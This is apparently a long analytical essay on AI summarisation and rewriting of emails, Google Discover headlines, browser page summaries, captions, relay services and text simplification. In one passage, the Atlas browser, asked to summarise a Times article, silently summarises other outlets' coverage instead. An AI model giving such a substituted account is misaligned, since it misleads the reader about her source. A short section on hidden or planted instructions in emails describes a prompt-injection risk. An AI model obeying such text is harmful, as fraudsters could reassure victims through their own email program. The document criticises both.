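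The sender's and recipient's interests conflict when the sender wants the summary to emphasise selling points. A gym might open an email with "First month free" and mention the twelve-month contract only in the last paragraph. A summariser that gives more weight to early text would repeat the gym's emphasis while appearing neutral, and would protect the recipient less than a balanced summary could.

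Adobe's *Optimize email for AI inboxes* describes marketing software that can generate an additional version of an email for AI assistants, with offers and links up front, while leaving the visible design unchanged. One aim is to discourage assistants from searching the web for other discounts. Adobe concedes that such searching "is useful to end users, but dilutes control for marketers". A recipient, who hasn't asked her assistant to represent the shop, would normally want it to find the better discount.

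A separate version written for AI can also go out of date. Adobe tells senders to regenerate it whenever they edit the main email. Otherwise, a shop could correct the price people see but leave the old one in the AI version. An email program can protect its users fairly simply by summarising what they see when they open the message. It could still use the AI version as a guide to which points matter, if it checks every claim against the visible text.

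### Hidden text and instructions in a message

Someone may also hide text in an email to deceive the recipient. This can distort the summary so that it doesn't match the message on her screen. Hidden text didn't change the summary in Merlin's test on Apple Mail, but one negative result with a 2024 model is weak evidence about other programs or determined attackers. Summarising only visible text removes most of the problem, although a program that reads image descriptions, as it should for blind users, has to allow for deceptive ones.

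Visible instructions cause trouble too, which is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to treat them as information by default. Many of these instructions would be honest, like the clinic's request to show its warfarin instruction in full. But if a model followed any request it found in an email, a fraudster posing as a bank could have it show a reassuring summary, and the reassurance would seem to come from the recipient's own email program.

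A request to show the sender's own words instead of a summary is safer than other requests, because granting it only restores the old preview. It should still be sent as a fixed setting that ordinary software reads, not as a sentence for the model to interpret. Email already handles unsubscribing this way. The sender attaches a machine-readable unsubscribe method, and the email program turns it into a button. Yahoo's *Subscription Hub* includes senders that support one of two such standards and have a good enough reputation.

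Apple could base an exemption from summaries on checks it already makes. Businesses that want their logo shown in Apple Mail must register and authenticate their emails, which proves that the messages come from their domain. Apple could let the same businesses mark an email "do not summarise". A fraudster who passed the checks would gain only a preview showing the opening lines of his email instead of a summary.

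As with phone alerts, advertisers would claim the exemption for everything, so recipients should be able to override it for promotions. Private individuals couldn't use the exemption, because Apple's scheme excludes addresses such as those at gmail.com. Their personal messages would still need to be shown word for word by default.

### Messages whose wording has legal weight

An email's exact wording matters more than its gist when it changes what the recipient owes or can safely do. If an insurer writes, "Your premium rises from £40 to £46 on 1 January unless you cancel by 18 December," the summary "Your premium changes on 1 January" is true but omits the cancellation deadline. The insurer would almost certainly rely on the email it sent, so the customer would bear the cost of the omission. Adobe warns senders that recipients who rely on previews may never see the legal footer, and that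 bad summaries can cause disputes over terms and opt-out language.

When an email appears to be a contract notice, the program should copy its deadlines, sums and conditions exactly, or show only the subject and first complete sentence. It will sometimes mistake an advert headed "Final notice: 20% off" for a contract notice, but that does little harm.

The unsubscribe button should use the email's machine-readable unsubscribe method, so that it works however the model summarises the footer. Apple Mail made its own button more prominent in iOS 26.1, according to the marketing agency Shift Paradigm. Confirmation messages also need to be summarised carefully. A summary could easily reduce "You have left our mailing list, but your paid subscription continues until you cancel it" to "You have unsubscribed", and the recipient would go on paying.

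Safety recalls are the most serious case, and the layout of the inbox can do as much damage as the summary. If a shop emails, "Unplug your heater now, even if it is switched off," and then sends two adverts, the adverts could hide the recall in Apple Mail, which can group a shop's emails into one entry showing at most two recent subject lines. In Merlin's tests, swiping to delete that entry deleted every email from the sender. Gmail's AI Inbox has a button that marks all the emails behind its topics as read, which would make an unopened recall look as if the recipient had read it.

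The program should therefore keep a recall out of groups and leave it unread until the recipient opens it. The preview should begin with the instruction to unplug the heater, in the shop's words. Scammers also send fake recalls, so the program should check that the email came from the shop's domain before giving it a special place in the inbox.

In *Brown v. Old Navy*, a case about emails that allegedly misstated how long a sale would last, the court held that Washington State's anti-spam law bars any false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email, as Manatt's *Email Marketers Beware* explains. If an email program replaced an accurate subject with a false one, the shopper would see the false claim under the retailer's name and might sue the retailer. White expects a dispute over an AI-written discount to reach court eventually, with the shop then trying to recover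 its costs from the inbox provider. The retailer could defend itself with a copy of the email it sent, but the provider would need a record of what its software displayed, and summaries made on a phone may leave none. Providers can avoid the problem by leaving the subject line unchanged, and readers would lose almost nothing.

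## Browsers and news feeds that rewrite pages and headlines

Google replaces some news headlines much as Yahoo Mail replaces subject lines. Its personalised Discover feed fills the front page of the Google app and sits to the left of the home screen on many Android phones. Since late 2025, Google has shown some stories in the feed under AI-generated headlines instead of the publishers' own, beside the publishers' names and pictures.

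### From "small UI experiment" to feature

Google launched AI summaries in Discover in the United States in July 2025, with the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Officially Gets AI-Generated Summaries* (2025) reports. By December, The Verge had found AI-generated headlines there too. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) quotes Google's reply that the headlines were part of "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users" that changed "the placement of existing headlines".

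Journalists found that Google Discover had replaced publishers' headlines with new ones. 9to5Google had told readers not to buy a 25-watt Qi2 wireless charger "hoping for faster speeds – just get the 'slower' one instead". Discover showed the article as "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which is false. The article's point was that the faster charger rarely makes much difference. Ars Technica had written that Valve's new games machine "looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one". According to The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*, this became "Steam Machine price revealed", though the article contained no price. The Decoder adds that Google tells publishers in its Discover rules to avoid clickbait.

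In January 2026 Google told The Verge that the AI headlines in Google Discover were now a feature. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* prints the statement. Google says the feature gives an overview of a topic that several sites have covered, and that its headline "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". Google also says the feature "performs well for user satisfaction".

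Google's first claim is right about how the feature is built. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) describes the card. The card shows up to three outlets' icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11", but lacks the Follow button that appears on a single outlet's story. Tapping the AI headline opens an AI summary, and tapping the label lists the articles under their real headlines. But the large picture comes from the first-named outlet, and tapping it opens that outlet's article. The publishers reply that a reader who sees an outlet's name and picture next to a headline will assume the outlet wrote it. The notice that AI can make mistakes appears only after the reader taps "See more".

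The publishers have the stronger argument. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) points out that some cards presented as covering a topic often link to just one story, so readers will take the card's headline as that article's own. CJR also found the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" promoting a PCMag article that reported the opposite, which would be a material error under any sensible test.

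When a card really does cover twelve outlets, Google could show the human-written headline from the outlet whose picture it uses. That headline might be slanted or fit only that outlet's angle, but the outlet would at least be responsible for its own words. If Google prefers to write its own headline, it could replace the outlet's name with a label such as "Google's summary of 12 reports".

User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, since a reader may be satisfied with a false headline saying the drone ban has ended. Google's statement gives no accuracy figure, and the published examples come from journalists who were looking for bad headlines, so nobody outside Google can say how common those are. 9to5Google easily found plenty of misleading headlines. It also found a messy but fair one about a fault in the Google Home app, though it hinted at a fix that didn't yet exist.

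Publishers can't easily leave Discover. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their traffic from Google rose from 37% to about 68%. Opting out of Discover's AI features in Search Console doesn't restore a publisher's original headline.

### Titles in search results

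In March 2026 The Verge reported that Google was also changing headlines in ordinary search results. According to 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*, "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google shortened the headline on a Verge writer's test of an AI tool marketed as helping people "cheat on everything" to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", leaving out that the tool hadn't helped.

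*Google's AI Is Rewriting Headlines* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Google's spokespeople called the rewriting "a small and narrow experiment". None of the new headlines carried a label. Sean Hollister of The Verge compared Google to a bookshop that tears the covers off its books and gives them new titles.

Google has retitled pages for years. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Using AI to Create Title Links on SERP* (2026) notes that the practice predates 2021, when it became much more frequent. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis that found Google had changed 61% of more than 80,000 page titles, and a follow-up that put the share at 76%. The older system follows rules to pick a title from existing wording, such as the page's main heading, the title its owner wrote for social media, or the text other sites use to link to it. The new test used a language model, and the headline "Marketing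 Teams at it Again" appeared nowhere in the article.

Older titles, like excerpts, can mislead by leaving things out. Generated titles can also contain claims that nobody made. The older method can still do harm, though. Every word of "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" was in the original headline, and a rule could have produced it, but it omits the reviewer's verdict and reads like an advert. An auditor can find invented wording with a simple text search of the page, but needs a person or a good checker to notice a missing verdict.

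Google told The Verge that if it ever launched something based on the experiment, it would not use a generative model. In April it told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out, though it would run similar experiments. Publishers had reason to be wary, because Google had also called its test of Discover headlines small about a month before making those headlines permanent. Search Engine Journal found no opt-out in Google's documentation on titles and no tool that tells a site when Google has changed a title, so editors have to search for their own articles to check.

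### What Google changed in October 2026

Google's AI Overviews list their sources on small cards with a line or two of description. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions*, reports that some of these descriptions are now AI summaries, written to suit the search, in wording that doesn't appear on the source page. He saw them in some but not all of his test searches.

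Having a model write the source cards is a small design change, but it makes an AI Overview harder to check. If an Overview says a clinic "recommends" a test and the source card quotes the clinic's "do not skip this test", a reader can see that "recommends" was wrong. If a model wrote the card too, she is comparing two Google paraphrases, which may contain the same error. Source cards are a good place to require verbatim text.

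Later that month Damien Andell, who follows Discover closely, noticed that some readers could no longer tap the sources under its AI summaries to see a list of the articles used. He found a setting in the software whose name referred to disabling the sources button. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Discover Testing Disabling Clicks In Sources Section*, couldn't reproduce the change and suspected a bug. Google's Rajan Patel then wrote on X that it was a bug in an experiment that Google had turned off, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google: Disabled Discover Clicks Were A Bug In An Experiment*. The setting's name suggests that somebody had at least built a way to disable the button on purpose. Still, Google reversed the change within days, far faster than Apple acted over its false alerts.

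### Page summaries in the browser

A browser's summary starts from a stronger position than a feed's, because the reader has chosen the page. In most browsers the process has four steps:

1. The reader opens the page, and the site's server sends it as it would to anyone.
2. She presses a button or types a request.
3. The browser extracts the text from the page it has already loaded and passes it to a model, on her device or on the provider's server.
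4. The model's answer appears in a panel beside the page.

When a browser summarises a page, the site's server only sends it, so the server's log records an ordinary visit. To stop the summary, the publisher would have to block the reader from the page.

The table describes the features as their makers introduced them in 2024 and 2025. Browsers change every few weeks, so anyone negotiating over a feature should check the current version.

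| Browser | What starts the summary | What the owner can see or block | Paywalled text | Is the source in view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, with Gemini | Reader opens the Gemini panel and asks | Sees an ordinary visit; can't block | Whatever the page has loaded | Yes, beside the summary |
| Edge, with Copilot | Reader opens the Copilot panel and asks | Same | Same | Yes, beside the summary |
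| Safari | Reader opens the stripped-down Reader view and taps Summarize | Same | Whatever Reader can extract | Yes, below the summary, without the site's design |
| Firefox link previews | Reader presses and holds a link, before visiting the page | Sees a labelled request and can refuse it | Fetched without the reader's login, so no subscriber-only text | No, only a title and a link |
| Comet, from Perplexity | Reader asks the assistant | Sees an ordinary visit; can't block | Whatever the page has loaded | Yes, beside the summary |
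| Atlas, from OpenAI | Reader asks ChatGPT in the side panel | Can't block the summary; blocking OpenAI's training crawler keeps the page out of training | Whatever the page has loaded | Usually |

Unlike the other browsers' summaries, Firefox's preview appears before the reader has visited the page. The browser fetches the page's code in the background, and a small model on the reader's computer writes a few key points. The reader may then decide not to visit, so the site has more to lose than it does from a side panel. To offset this, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, attaches a label called x-firefox-ai to the request so that a site can recognise it and choose what to send.

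Other browsers could copy the label for pages they fetch on the reader's behalf. Sending it whenever someone summarises a page already on their screen would be a mistake, because a site could use it to shut out everyone who needs help with reading. It would also reveal to the site something about the patient with the brain injury that she never chose to disclose.

### Text behind a paywall

A loaded page can include the text of articles the reader hasn't paid for, depending on how the publisher built its paywall. Some publishers keep the article on the server until a subscriber logs in. Others send the whole text to everybody and cover it with a payment box, which hides it from a person but not from software that reads the page's code.

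In *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the AI browsers Atlas and Comet for the text of a 9,000-word, subscriber-only MIT Technology Review article. Both retrieved it. The ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity apps said they couldn't, because the magazine had blocked their companies' crawlers.

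It would be fairer for a browser to summarise only what its user could see by scrolling, even if the publisher has already sent the paywalled text to the user's computer. Browser makers have some grounds to object, since older reading modes also reveal that text and a publisher that cares could keep it on its server. But the reader hasn't got past the paywall herself, and most readers wouldn't know how. Many publishers already mark the paid part of a page in its code so that Google's search crawler can recognise it, and a browser could read the same mark.

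A reader who subscribes has paid for the article and may have an assistant condense it, but the assistant's provider shouldn't use her copy to answer someone who hasn't paid.

### Interfaces that let a site reword its own page

Browsers also offer their models to websites. Since version 138, released in June 2025, Chrome has included the Summarizer, an interface through which a page's own code hands text to a model on the visitor's device and gets a summary back. The site chooses a type, such as key points or a headline, and one of three lengths. For the clinic's notice, the code could be this short:

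```
const summarizer = await Summarizer.create({
  type: "key-points",
  length: "short"
});
const summary = await summarizer.summarize(noticeText);
```

The first command prepares the model, which Chrome may have to download, and the second sends it the notice. The target length is three bullet points for a "short" list and seven for a "long" one. The clinic's notice has seven sentences, nearly all of them instructions, so the short setting would be bound to leave some out. A companion interface, the Rewriter, can make a text longer, shorter, more formal or more casual. Chrome was still testing it with volunteer sites when the Summarizer launched.

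Consent is mostly not an issue here, because the clinic wrote both the notice and the code that shortens it. It becomes an issue again when a site summarises text that others wrote. If a patients' forum runs its members' posts through the Summarizer, the forum becomes the provider and its members become the senders. The interface can't detect who wrote the text, so the forum should tell members about the summaries before they post, and keep each post readable beside any summary. Browser extensions can call the same interface on other people's pages, where the argument from the reader's freedom applies again.

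Fidelity is hard to ensure because the clinic doesn't choose the model. Chrome supplies a version of Google's Gemini, Edge supplies a Microsoft model, and either may change with an update. Two patients could read different summaries of the same notice on the clinic's own page, without anyone at the clinic having seen either. If the text is fixed, it is much safer to generate the summary once, have the receptionist correct it, and publish it as ordinary text.

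The interfaces make more sense for text that visitors write themselves. A patient describing her symptoms in the clinic's contact form might want a clearer version before she sends it. She is both the sender and the person asking for the change, and she can check the result.

### The ad-blocker cases

A publisher that can't detect or block a summariser may ask a court to stop it. The closest test so far concerns software that removes adverts. Axel Springer, which publishes the German newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, has sued Eyeo, the Cologne company behind Adblock Plus, on two different legal theories.

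The earlier suit was about unfair competition. Eyeo's software blocks adverts by default but lets through those that meet its standards, and Eyeo charges large companies for letting theirs through. In April 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Eyeo. An important reason was that readers, not Eyeo, decide whether to install the blocker. The judges also thought publishers could defend themselves, for example by shutting out readers who block adverts.

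The first reason applies well to a summary that the reader requests, but the second doesn't. A site can detect an ad blocker because its adverts fail to load, whereas a summary in a side panel leaves no trace on the page, so a publisher that wanted to shut out people who use summaries couldn't identify them.

Springer's other suit argues that ad blocking infringes its copyright in software. A browser turns the code a server sends into a tree-like model of the page in the computer's memory, with every heading, picture and advert as a separate item, and draws the screen from that model. An ad blocker stops some items from loading and hides others. Springer argues that its pages' code is a computer program, and that altering the structures the browser builds from it is an unauthorised adaptation of that program.

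Two Hamburg courts rejected this, the regional court in 2022 and the higher regional court in 2023, because in their view the blocker affected how the page ran without changing the program itself. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly overturned the second ruling and sent the case back to Hamburg. It found that the Hamburg judges had not established precisely what the protected program was, but it did not hold that ad blockers infringe copyright. A browser turns some of a page's code into an intermediate form called bytecode, and the court couldn't rule out that the bytecode, or the code the browser generates from it, is protected and that the blocker alters it. The Hamburg court had to examine those technical facts.

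A ruling on video game cheating software gives Eyeo a useful precedent. Datel sold software that let players cheat on Sony's PlayStation Portable by changing values a game kept in memory while it ran. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive on software copyright doesn't protect such values, as long as changing them doesn't allow anyone to reproduce the program. An ad blocker resembles Datel's software if it changes data that a page uses rather than the page's code, which is roughly what the Federal Court wanted the Hamburg court to find out.

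If Springer eventually wins, side-panel summaries would be largely safe because they leave the page's structure alone. Tools that change the page in place would be at risk, including translators, colour filters and extensions that replace sentences with simpler ones. Mozilla warned after the 2025 ruling that a ban on ad blockers could reach such tools. Springer's theory would therefore threaten a colour-blind reader's filter but not a panel that misquotes a clinic, because software copyright protects a page's code rather than its meaning, which is what senders mostly want protected.

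Even if Springer lost completely, a ruling that readers may remove adverts would do little to settle whether a company may summarise an article in new sentences and show them under the newspaper's name, because an ad blocker leaves the journalist's words unchanged.

### Where a browser stops acting for the reader

Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska asked Atlas to summarise articles from PCMag and the *New York Times*, whose owners were suing OpenAI over copyright. Atlas avoided the articles. It based its summary of the *Times* piece on coverage in four other outlets, three of which had licensing deals with OpenAI.

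The reader asked OpenAI's browser what the *Times* article she had open said, and it summarised other newspapers' reporting instead, apparently because OpenAI was in a lawsuit. OpenAI may have had good legal reasons to avoid the text, but then the honest response was to tell her that the browser couldn't summarise the page. Instead, the software chose what she would read, as an editor does, for reasons that had nothing to do with her. This was also bad for the *Times*, since a reader could easily mistake the result for a summary of its article.

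An auditor can test for this by giving a browser the same request on pages from a publisher that is suing its maker, one that has a licensing deal with the maker, and one that has neither a lawsuit nor a deal, then comparing how often the summary draws on the page itself. Payments need the same scrutiny. Perplexity announced in August 2025 that publishers would share the revenue from a subscription called Comet Plus, partly according to how often its assistant uses their work. That is a reasonable way to pay them, but it would become a problem if the assistant began to prefer publishers in the scheme when the reader had asked about something else.

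Another sign is whether the provider reuses the summary. A summary written for one reader from the page she opened is close to what her secretary would produce. If the provider stores that summary and shows it to other people who come across the link, it is distributing its own text about someone else's article.

In Discover, Google picks the topic, writes the headline and sends it to people who haven't asked for anything in particular, as a newspaper's front page does. Readers can fairly expect Google, like a newspaper, to put its name on what it writes and correct its mistakes. Google seems likely to go further. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes job listings for teams that would generate AI content for the feed as well as recommend content. If the generated content is no longer based on a particular article, readers will have no original headline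 to tap through to.

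## Captions, relay services and simplified text

Easy access to the original doesn't help somebody who can't read, see or hear it. A deaf patient can't listen to the clinic's voicemail, a blind patient can't see the map on its website, and the patient with the brain injury gets lost in the notice. They rely on the converted version to get the message. If senders could refuse every kind of conversion, most readers would be somewhat inconvenienced, but these patients would be cut off from the information.

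Something like this happened in 2009, when Amazon released the Kindle 2, an e-reader that could read books aloud in a synthetic voice. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objected that authors sell audio rights separately, and Amazon soon let publishers switch the voice off for individual titles. The Guild had a real interest in protecting income from audiobooks, but switching off the voice left blind readers unable to read books that sighted readers still could. Disability groups picketed the Guild's offices that April.

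A web page's refusal of AI use could currently apply to text simplifiers too, because the IETF's draft exempts translation and transcription but not simplification. Since the 1990s, US telephone rules have set standards for human operators who relay calls for disabled people, and those standards can help in deciding which tools should override a refusal.

### What a relay operator may change

A telecommunications relay service lets someone who is deaf or has a speech disability talk by phone to someone who hears and speaks. In the traditional version, a human operator types what the hearing person says and reads aloud what the other person types. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, sets minimum standards for operators in section 64.604 of its rules. The text is available on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

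Relay operators may not intentionally alter a conversation. They must relay all of it verbatim "unless the relay user specifically requests summarization" or asks for sign language interpretation. They may not disclose what anyone said. They also may not keep any record of it after the call, with a narrow exception for callers with speech disabilities.

When a deaf patient phones a clinic through a relay operator, the operator types everything the receptionist says, from parking directions to a warning about warfarin. The operator may condense it only if the patient asks, for example by typing "just the time and place, please". The receptionist can neither require a summary nor forbid one. The rule also protects her, because she can assume that her warning got through unless the patient chose to do without it. With Apple's first notification summaries, by contrast, owners who wanted the full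 text had to turn the feature off.

The ban on keeping records also avoids the main complaint in the lawsuits over AI notetakers, because a relay provider can't train a model on the receptionist's words if it may not keep them after she hangs up.

The word "intentionally" suits people better than software. An operator who leaves out an insult to spare the patient's feelings does so on purpose, but a language model can turn "do not skip this test" into a recommendation without intent, and its provider may not know about the change. A rule for software therefore also needs a standard for the result.

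### Four requirements for captions

The FCC has such a standard for television, which eCFR's *Closed captioning of televised video programming* sets out under four headings:

- Accuracy. Captions match the spoken words in order, and may paraphrase only when there isn't time for the full wording. They reproduce deliberate slang and bad grammar, and they identify speakers, music and sound effects that a viewer can't see.
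- Synchronicity. Captions start and stop with the speech, at a speed people can read.
- Completeness. Captions run from the beginning of the programme to the end.
- Placement. Captions don't cover faces or other important text.

When deciding whether a captioning error is trivial enough to excuse, the FCC considers, for example, whether viewers could still follow the programme and whether the fault kept happening. It sets no minimum accuracy score, but its recommended practices for companies that caption live programmes include a formula for accuracy, which is the total number of words minus the errors, divided by the total. Seventy errors in 7,000 words give an accuracy of 99%.

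A dangerous caption would pass under that formula. The clinic's notice has about seventy words, so captions that dropped only the "not" from "do not skip this test" would score 69/70, or 98.6%, while captions that misspelled three street names would score 95.7%. Counting words works well enough for an hour of television, where most errors are small. For a health notice, an auditor also needs to count material errors.

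The network or other company that supplies the programme has the duty to caption it, so here the sender answers for the conversion. This makes sense when the sender knows the conversion is happening and can choose who does it. The clinic cannot know when its phone alerts are being converted or choose who converts them.

### How the rules judge speech recognition

The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), a package of proposals from January, describes how far software has replaced operators. Since 2020 the FCC has certified several providers that caption phone calls using only speech recognition. In late 2024 it certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to run relay calls with no operator, using speech recognition in one direction and a synthetic voice in the other.

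Applicants have to explain how they will meet each minimum standard, and an FCC testing lab measures how accurate their captions are and how far they lag behind the speech. The FCC compares the results with those of existing providers. It proposed numerical standards in 2020 and was still developing them this January, so for now the test is roughly whether software does as well as those providers.

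The FCC believes that automated captions often match or beat human ones, at lower cost. In January, its fund for these services paid $1.05 a minute for automated captions and $1.40 for captions made with human help. The lab results support the FCC's view on average, but captions can still be poor for a caller with a strong accent or a bad line. Accessibility advocates and researchers have raised concerns about how fully automated relay performs on real calls and want objective measures.

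One proposal raises the question of whether automated relay should meet a stricter accuracy standard than captioned calls. The FCC should probably adopt the stricter standard, because most people who use captioned calls can hear some of the conversation and compare it with the text, whereas most relay users have only the text. For the same reason, a summary that replaces a message should meet a stricter standard than one shown beside it. The proposal also raises the question of whether every relay provider should have to offer a human operator. Accessibility organisations made a similar request for captioned calls in 2024.

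Another proposal would help senders. In video relay, a deaf person signs to an on-screen interpreter, who speaks to the hearing person. The FCC suggests captioning the interpreter's voice so that the signer can read and correct what the interpreter says for her. Phone makers don't offer the clinic a similar check on its own alerts.

### Interpreters' codes

Interpreters can be complete but not verbatim, because languages don't match word for word. The code of conduct from Nevada Courts (2025) forbids court interpreters to alter, omit, add or explain anything. They should also preserve the speaker's tone, style and level of formality. The courts may remove interpreters from their official lists for breaking the code.

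Under that code, an interpreter couldn't simplify what someone says, as a text simplifier does. If a lawyer asks a witness a convoluted question, the interpreter has to produce an equally convoluted one. A witness who gets lost can say so, and the lawyer then chooses simpler words.

Sign language interpreters have more room to rephrase. *A Comparison*, a presentation, compares Minnesota's court code with the code of two national organisations for deaf people and their interpreters. Under the national code, as quoted there, interpreters should convey the "content and spirit" of a message in the language clients most readily understand. The difference probably reflects the setting, since a small change to a witness's answer can affect a verdict, while a patient at a clinic mainly needs to understand. Neither code allows interpreters to choose which parts of a message to pass on.

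### Why simpler text loses meaning

Simplifying a text usually changes its content at least slightly. A writer who comes to a hard word such as "warfarin" can keep it, explain it or replace it. Keeping it leaves the text difficult, explaining it adds content, and replacing it with "your blood medicine" makes the text also apply to patients who take a different blood medicine.

Shorter sentences cause a similar problem. "If you are having a fasting test, eat nothing after midnight" could become "Some tests are fasting tests. Eat nothing after midnight." Each new sentence is easier to read than the original, but the instruction no longer applies only to people having a fasting test.

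The difficult words in a legal text are often the ones that matter. Suppose a lease lets the landlord enter "on reasonable notice", and a simplification tool writes "The landlord will tell you before coming in." A tenant who reads only that version won't know that she can object to five minutes' warning. She is also bound by the lease she signed, whatever the tool wrote, so a tool that simplifies legal text should always show the original clause alongside its version.

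### Google's attempt to lose as little as possible

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, explain how a team at Google built the system behind the Simplify feature, which aims to be "minimally lossy". One model rewrites the text, and two others grade the result for readability and fidelity. The fidelity grader compares the two texts claim by claim and gives penalty points for each loss, gain or distortion:

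| Type of error | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Whole claim missing | 2 |
| Loss | Detail lost | 1 |
| Loss | Nuance lost | 2 |
| Gain | False addition | 4 |
| Gain | Off-topic addition | 1 |
| Distortion | No longer factual | 4 |
| Distortion | Significant change of meaning | 3 |
| Distortion | Minor change of meaning | 1 |

The software subtracted a tenth of the total penalties from the readability score, which ran from 1 to 10. Another model used these combined scores to improve the simplifier's instructions across 824 rounds. The researchers then picked the final instructions by hand from the best-performing versions.

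Because the penalty is divided by ten, one extra point of readability cancels out ten penalty points, the equivalent of five missing claims. The development texts averaged 62 words, so five claims could be most of the text. Leaving out the clinic's warfarin instruction would lower the score by 0.2 of a point. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement, and the good results suggest that the system didn't exploit them badly. A provider of health information should still treat some losses as disqualifying, however readable the result.

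The team recruited 4,563 people from a survey platform for its reading trial and used 31 texts on six subjects, from medical research to leases. Participants had no background in the subject they read about. The team assigned them at random to read the original, the simplified version or both, and let only some of them look back at the text while answering questions. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options. The question writers hadn't seen the simplified versions, which is a good design feature because participants' scores could then fall if the simplifier had dropped an important point.

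Among people who could look back, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 44.3% to 48.2%, an overall gain of 4 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3 points). The gain was largest for medical research. It was 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when people couldn't look back.

The simplified texts helped, although readers still got more than half the questions wrong. Their confidence and sense of ease improved more consistently across subjects than their accuracy did, and Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension. This is worrying for patients, who may stop asking questions once a text feels easy.

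The medical result also rests on only five texts, so another five might have given a noticeably different figure. The study recruited the general public, so it provides little evidence about the patient with the brain injury, who might gain much more or might need a different kind of help. The earlier trials with disabled readers that the paper cites were very small. One had 18 people with intellectual disabilities, and another had 23 dyslexic readers.

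Some of the paper's own showcase examples lose meaning. The question with the largest improvement, 38 points, was about a passage on a lung disease. The original called the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. The simplified version says it is "becoming more common", which is a different claim and could be false. "A lack of specific treatment options" also became "limited treatment options". The question asked what happens to patients' lungs, so neither change affected anyone's score. Another of the top three examples described a test of a drug's "suppressive effect" on movement caused by alcohol, but the simplified version mentions only how the drug "affected" it.

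People did worse on some questions with the simplified text. The team couldn't tell whether this was due to chance or distortion, and says a larger study would be needed to find out. Such a study should ask about qualifications and exceptions as well as main points, because those seem to be what simplification loses.

### Descriptions of pictures, and synthetic voices

A picture has no words to relay, so anyone describing it must choose what to mention. Suppose the clinic's website has a map of Mill Street with an arrow to the side entrance, because the front door has steps. A receptionist writing the image's alternative text, the description that a blind person's screen reader speaks, would mention the steps. A model that sees only the picture might produce "a street map with a red arrow", which is accurate but useless. If it guessed that the arrow marks the main entrance, it would mislead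 the reader. The model would do better if the software also gave it the text around the picture.

Who should answer for a wrong description depends on who chose it:

- If the clinic's web software wrote the description and the clinic published it, the clinic should answer for it as if the receptionist had written it.
- If the clinic left the description blank and the patient's phone supplied one, the phone's provider made the mistake, though the clinic shares the blame for leaving a gap.
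- If the clinic wrote a good description and the phone spoke its own instead, the fault is the provider's alone. The phone should speak the clinic's version first and offer an AI description on request, announced as such.

Providers can also warn people not to rely on AI descriptions for medicines or for finding their way. The warning is fair, but a blind patient holding a pill bottle may have nobody to ask. A provider that knows people will use the tool this way should have it read out the label's exact words and indicate when it can't read them.

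Text-to-speech is the most faithful of these conversions because it keeps every word, but it can still mislead. A voice that reads "8 Mill St" as "eight Mill Saint" may send someone to the wrong place. Since 2015 the FCC has required broadcasters that show emergency information as text during a programme to speak it on a second audio channel. The original rule, which the FCC has now amended, required synthetic voices to pronounce the names of streets and shelters correctly (Butts, 2026, *FCC Amends Audible Crawl Rules for Broadcasters*). The FCC was still asking in January how to measure the clarity of synthetic voices on relay calls.

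### Copyright exceptions for accessible formats

A provider that wants to override a publisher's refusal may point out that copyright law already lets some people convert books without permission. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 requires member countries to allow copies in accessible formats, such as braille and audio. It covers people who are blind, people whose visual, perceptual or reading disability stops them reading print as others do, and people who physically can't hold a book or turn its pages. It does not cover deaf people or film captions. The EU implemented the treaty through a directive in 2017, and the United States did so by amending section 121 of its Copyright Act in 2018.

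| | Who may make the copy | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty's model exception | Recognised non-profit bodies; the reader or a helper, for personal use | Only changes needed for access; copies only for the people covered |
| EU directive | Much the same | Copy must respect the work's integrity; a contract can't remove the right |
| US section 121 | Non-profit or government bodies whose main mission includes serving disabled people | Published text and musical notation; copies only for the people covered |

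An AI summary for the general public fails almost all of these conditions. It goes to everyone and is usually made by a company for profit. It also changes far more than access requires, because a blind patient needs to hear the whole notice, and cutting two-thirds of it does not make it more accessible to her. A private email falls outside the treaty anyway, because the treaty covers only works that have been made public. The summary may still be lawful on other grounds, such as fair use in the United States, but then it has no stronger case than any other summary for overriding a refusal.

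Reading aloud is much easier to defend. A blind reader in the EU who has her phone read a newspaper article to her makes a copy for her own use, and the phone's maker has only supplied the tool. The patient with the brain injury is a harder case. She may well have a reading disability under the treaty, but its definition refers to "visual function", which fits badly with someone who sees the words but can't follow them. Simplified wording would also have to count as a change that her disability requires.

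In the United States, section 121 doesn't let readers make their own copies, so she would have to rely on fair use. She has a helpful precedent in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), in which an appeals court held that a group of university libraries could give readers with print disabilities the full text of scanned books.

### Telling an accessibility tool from a summariser

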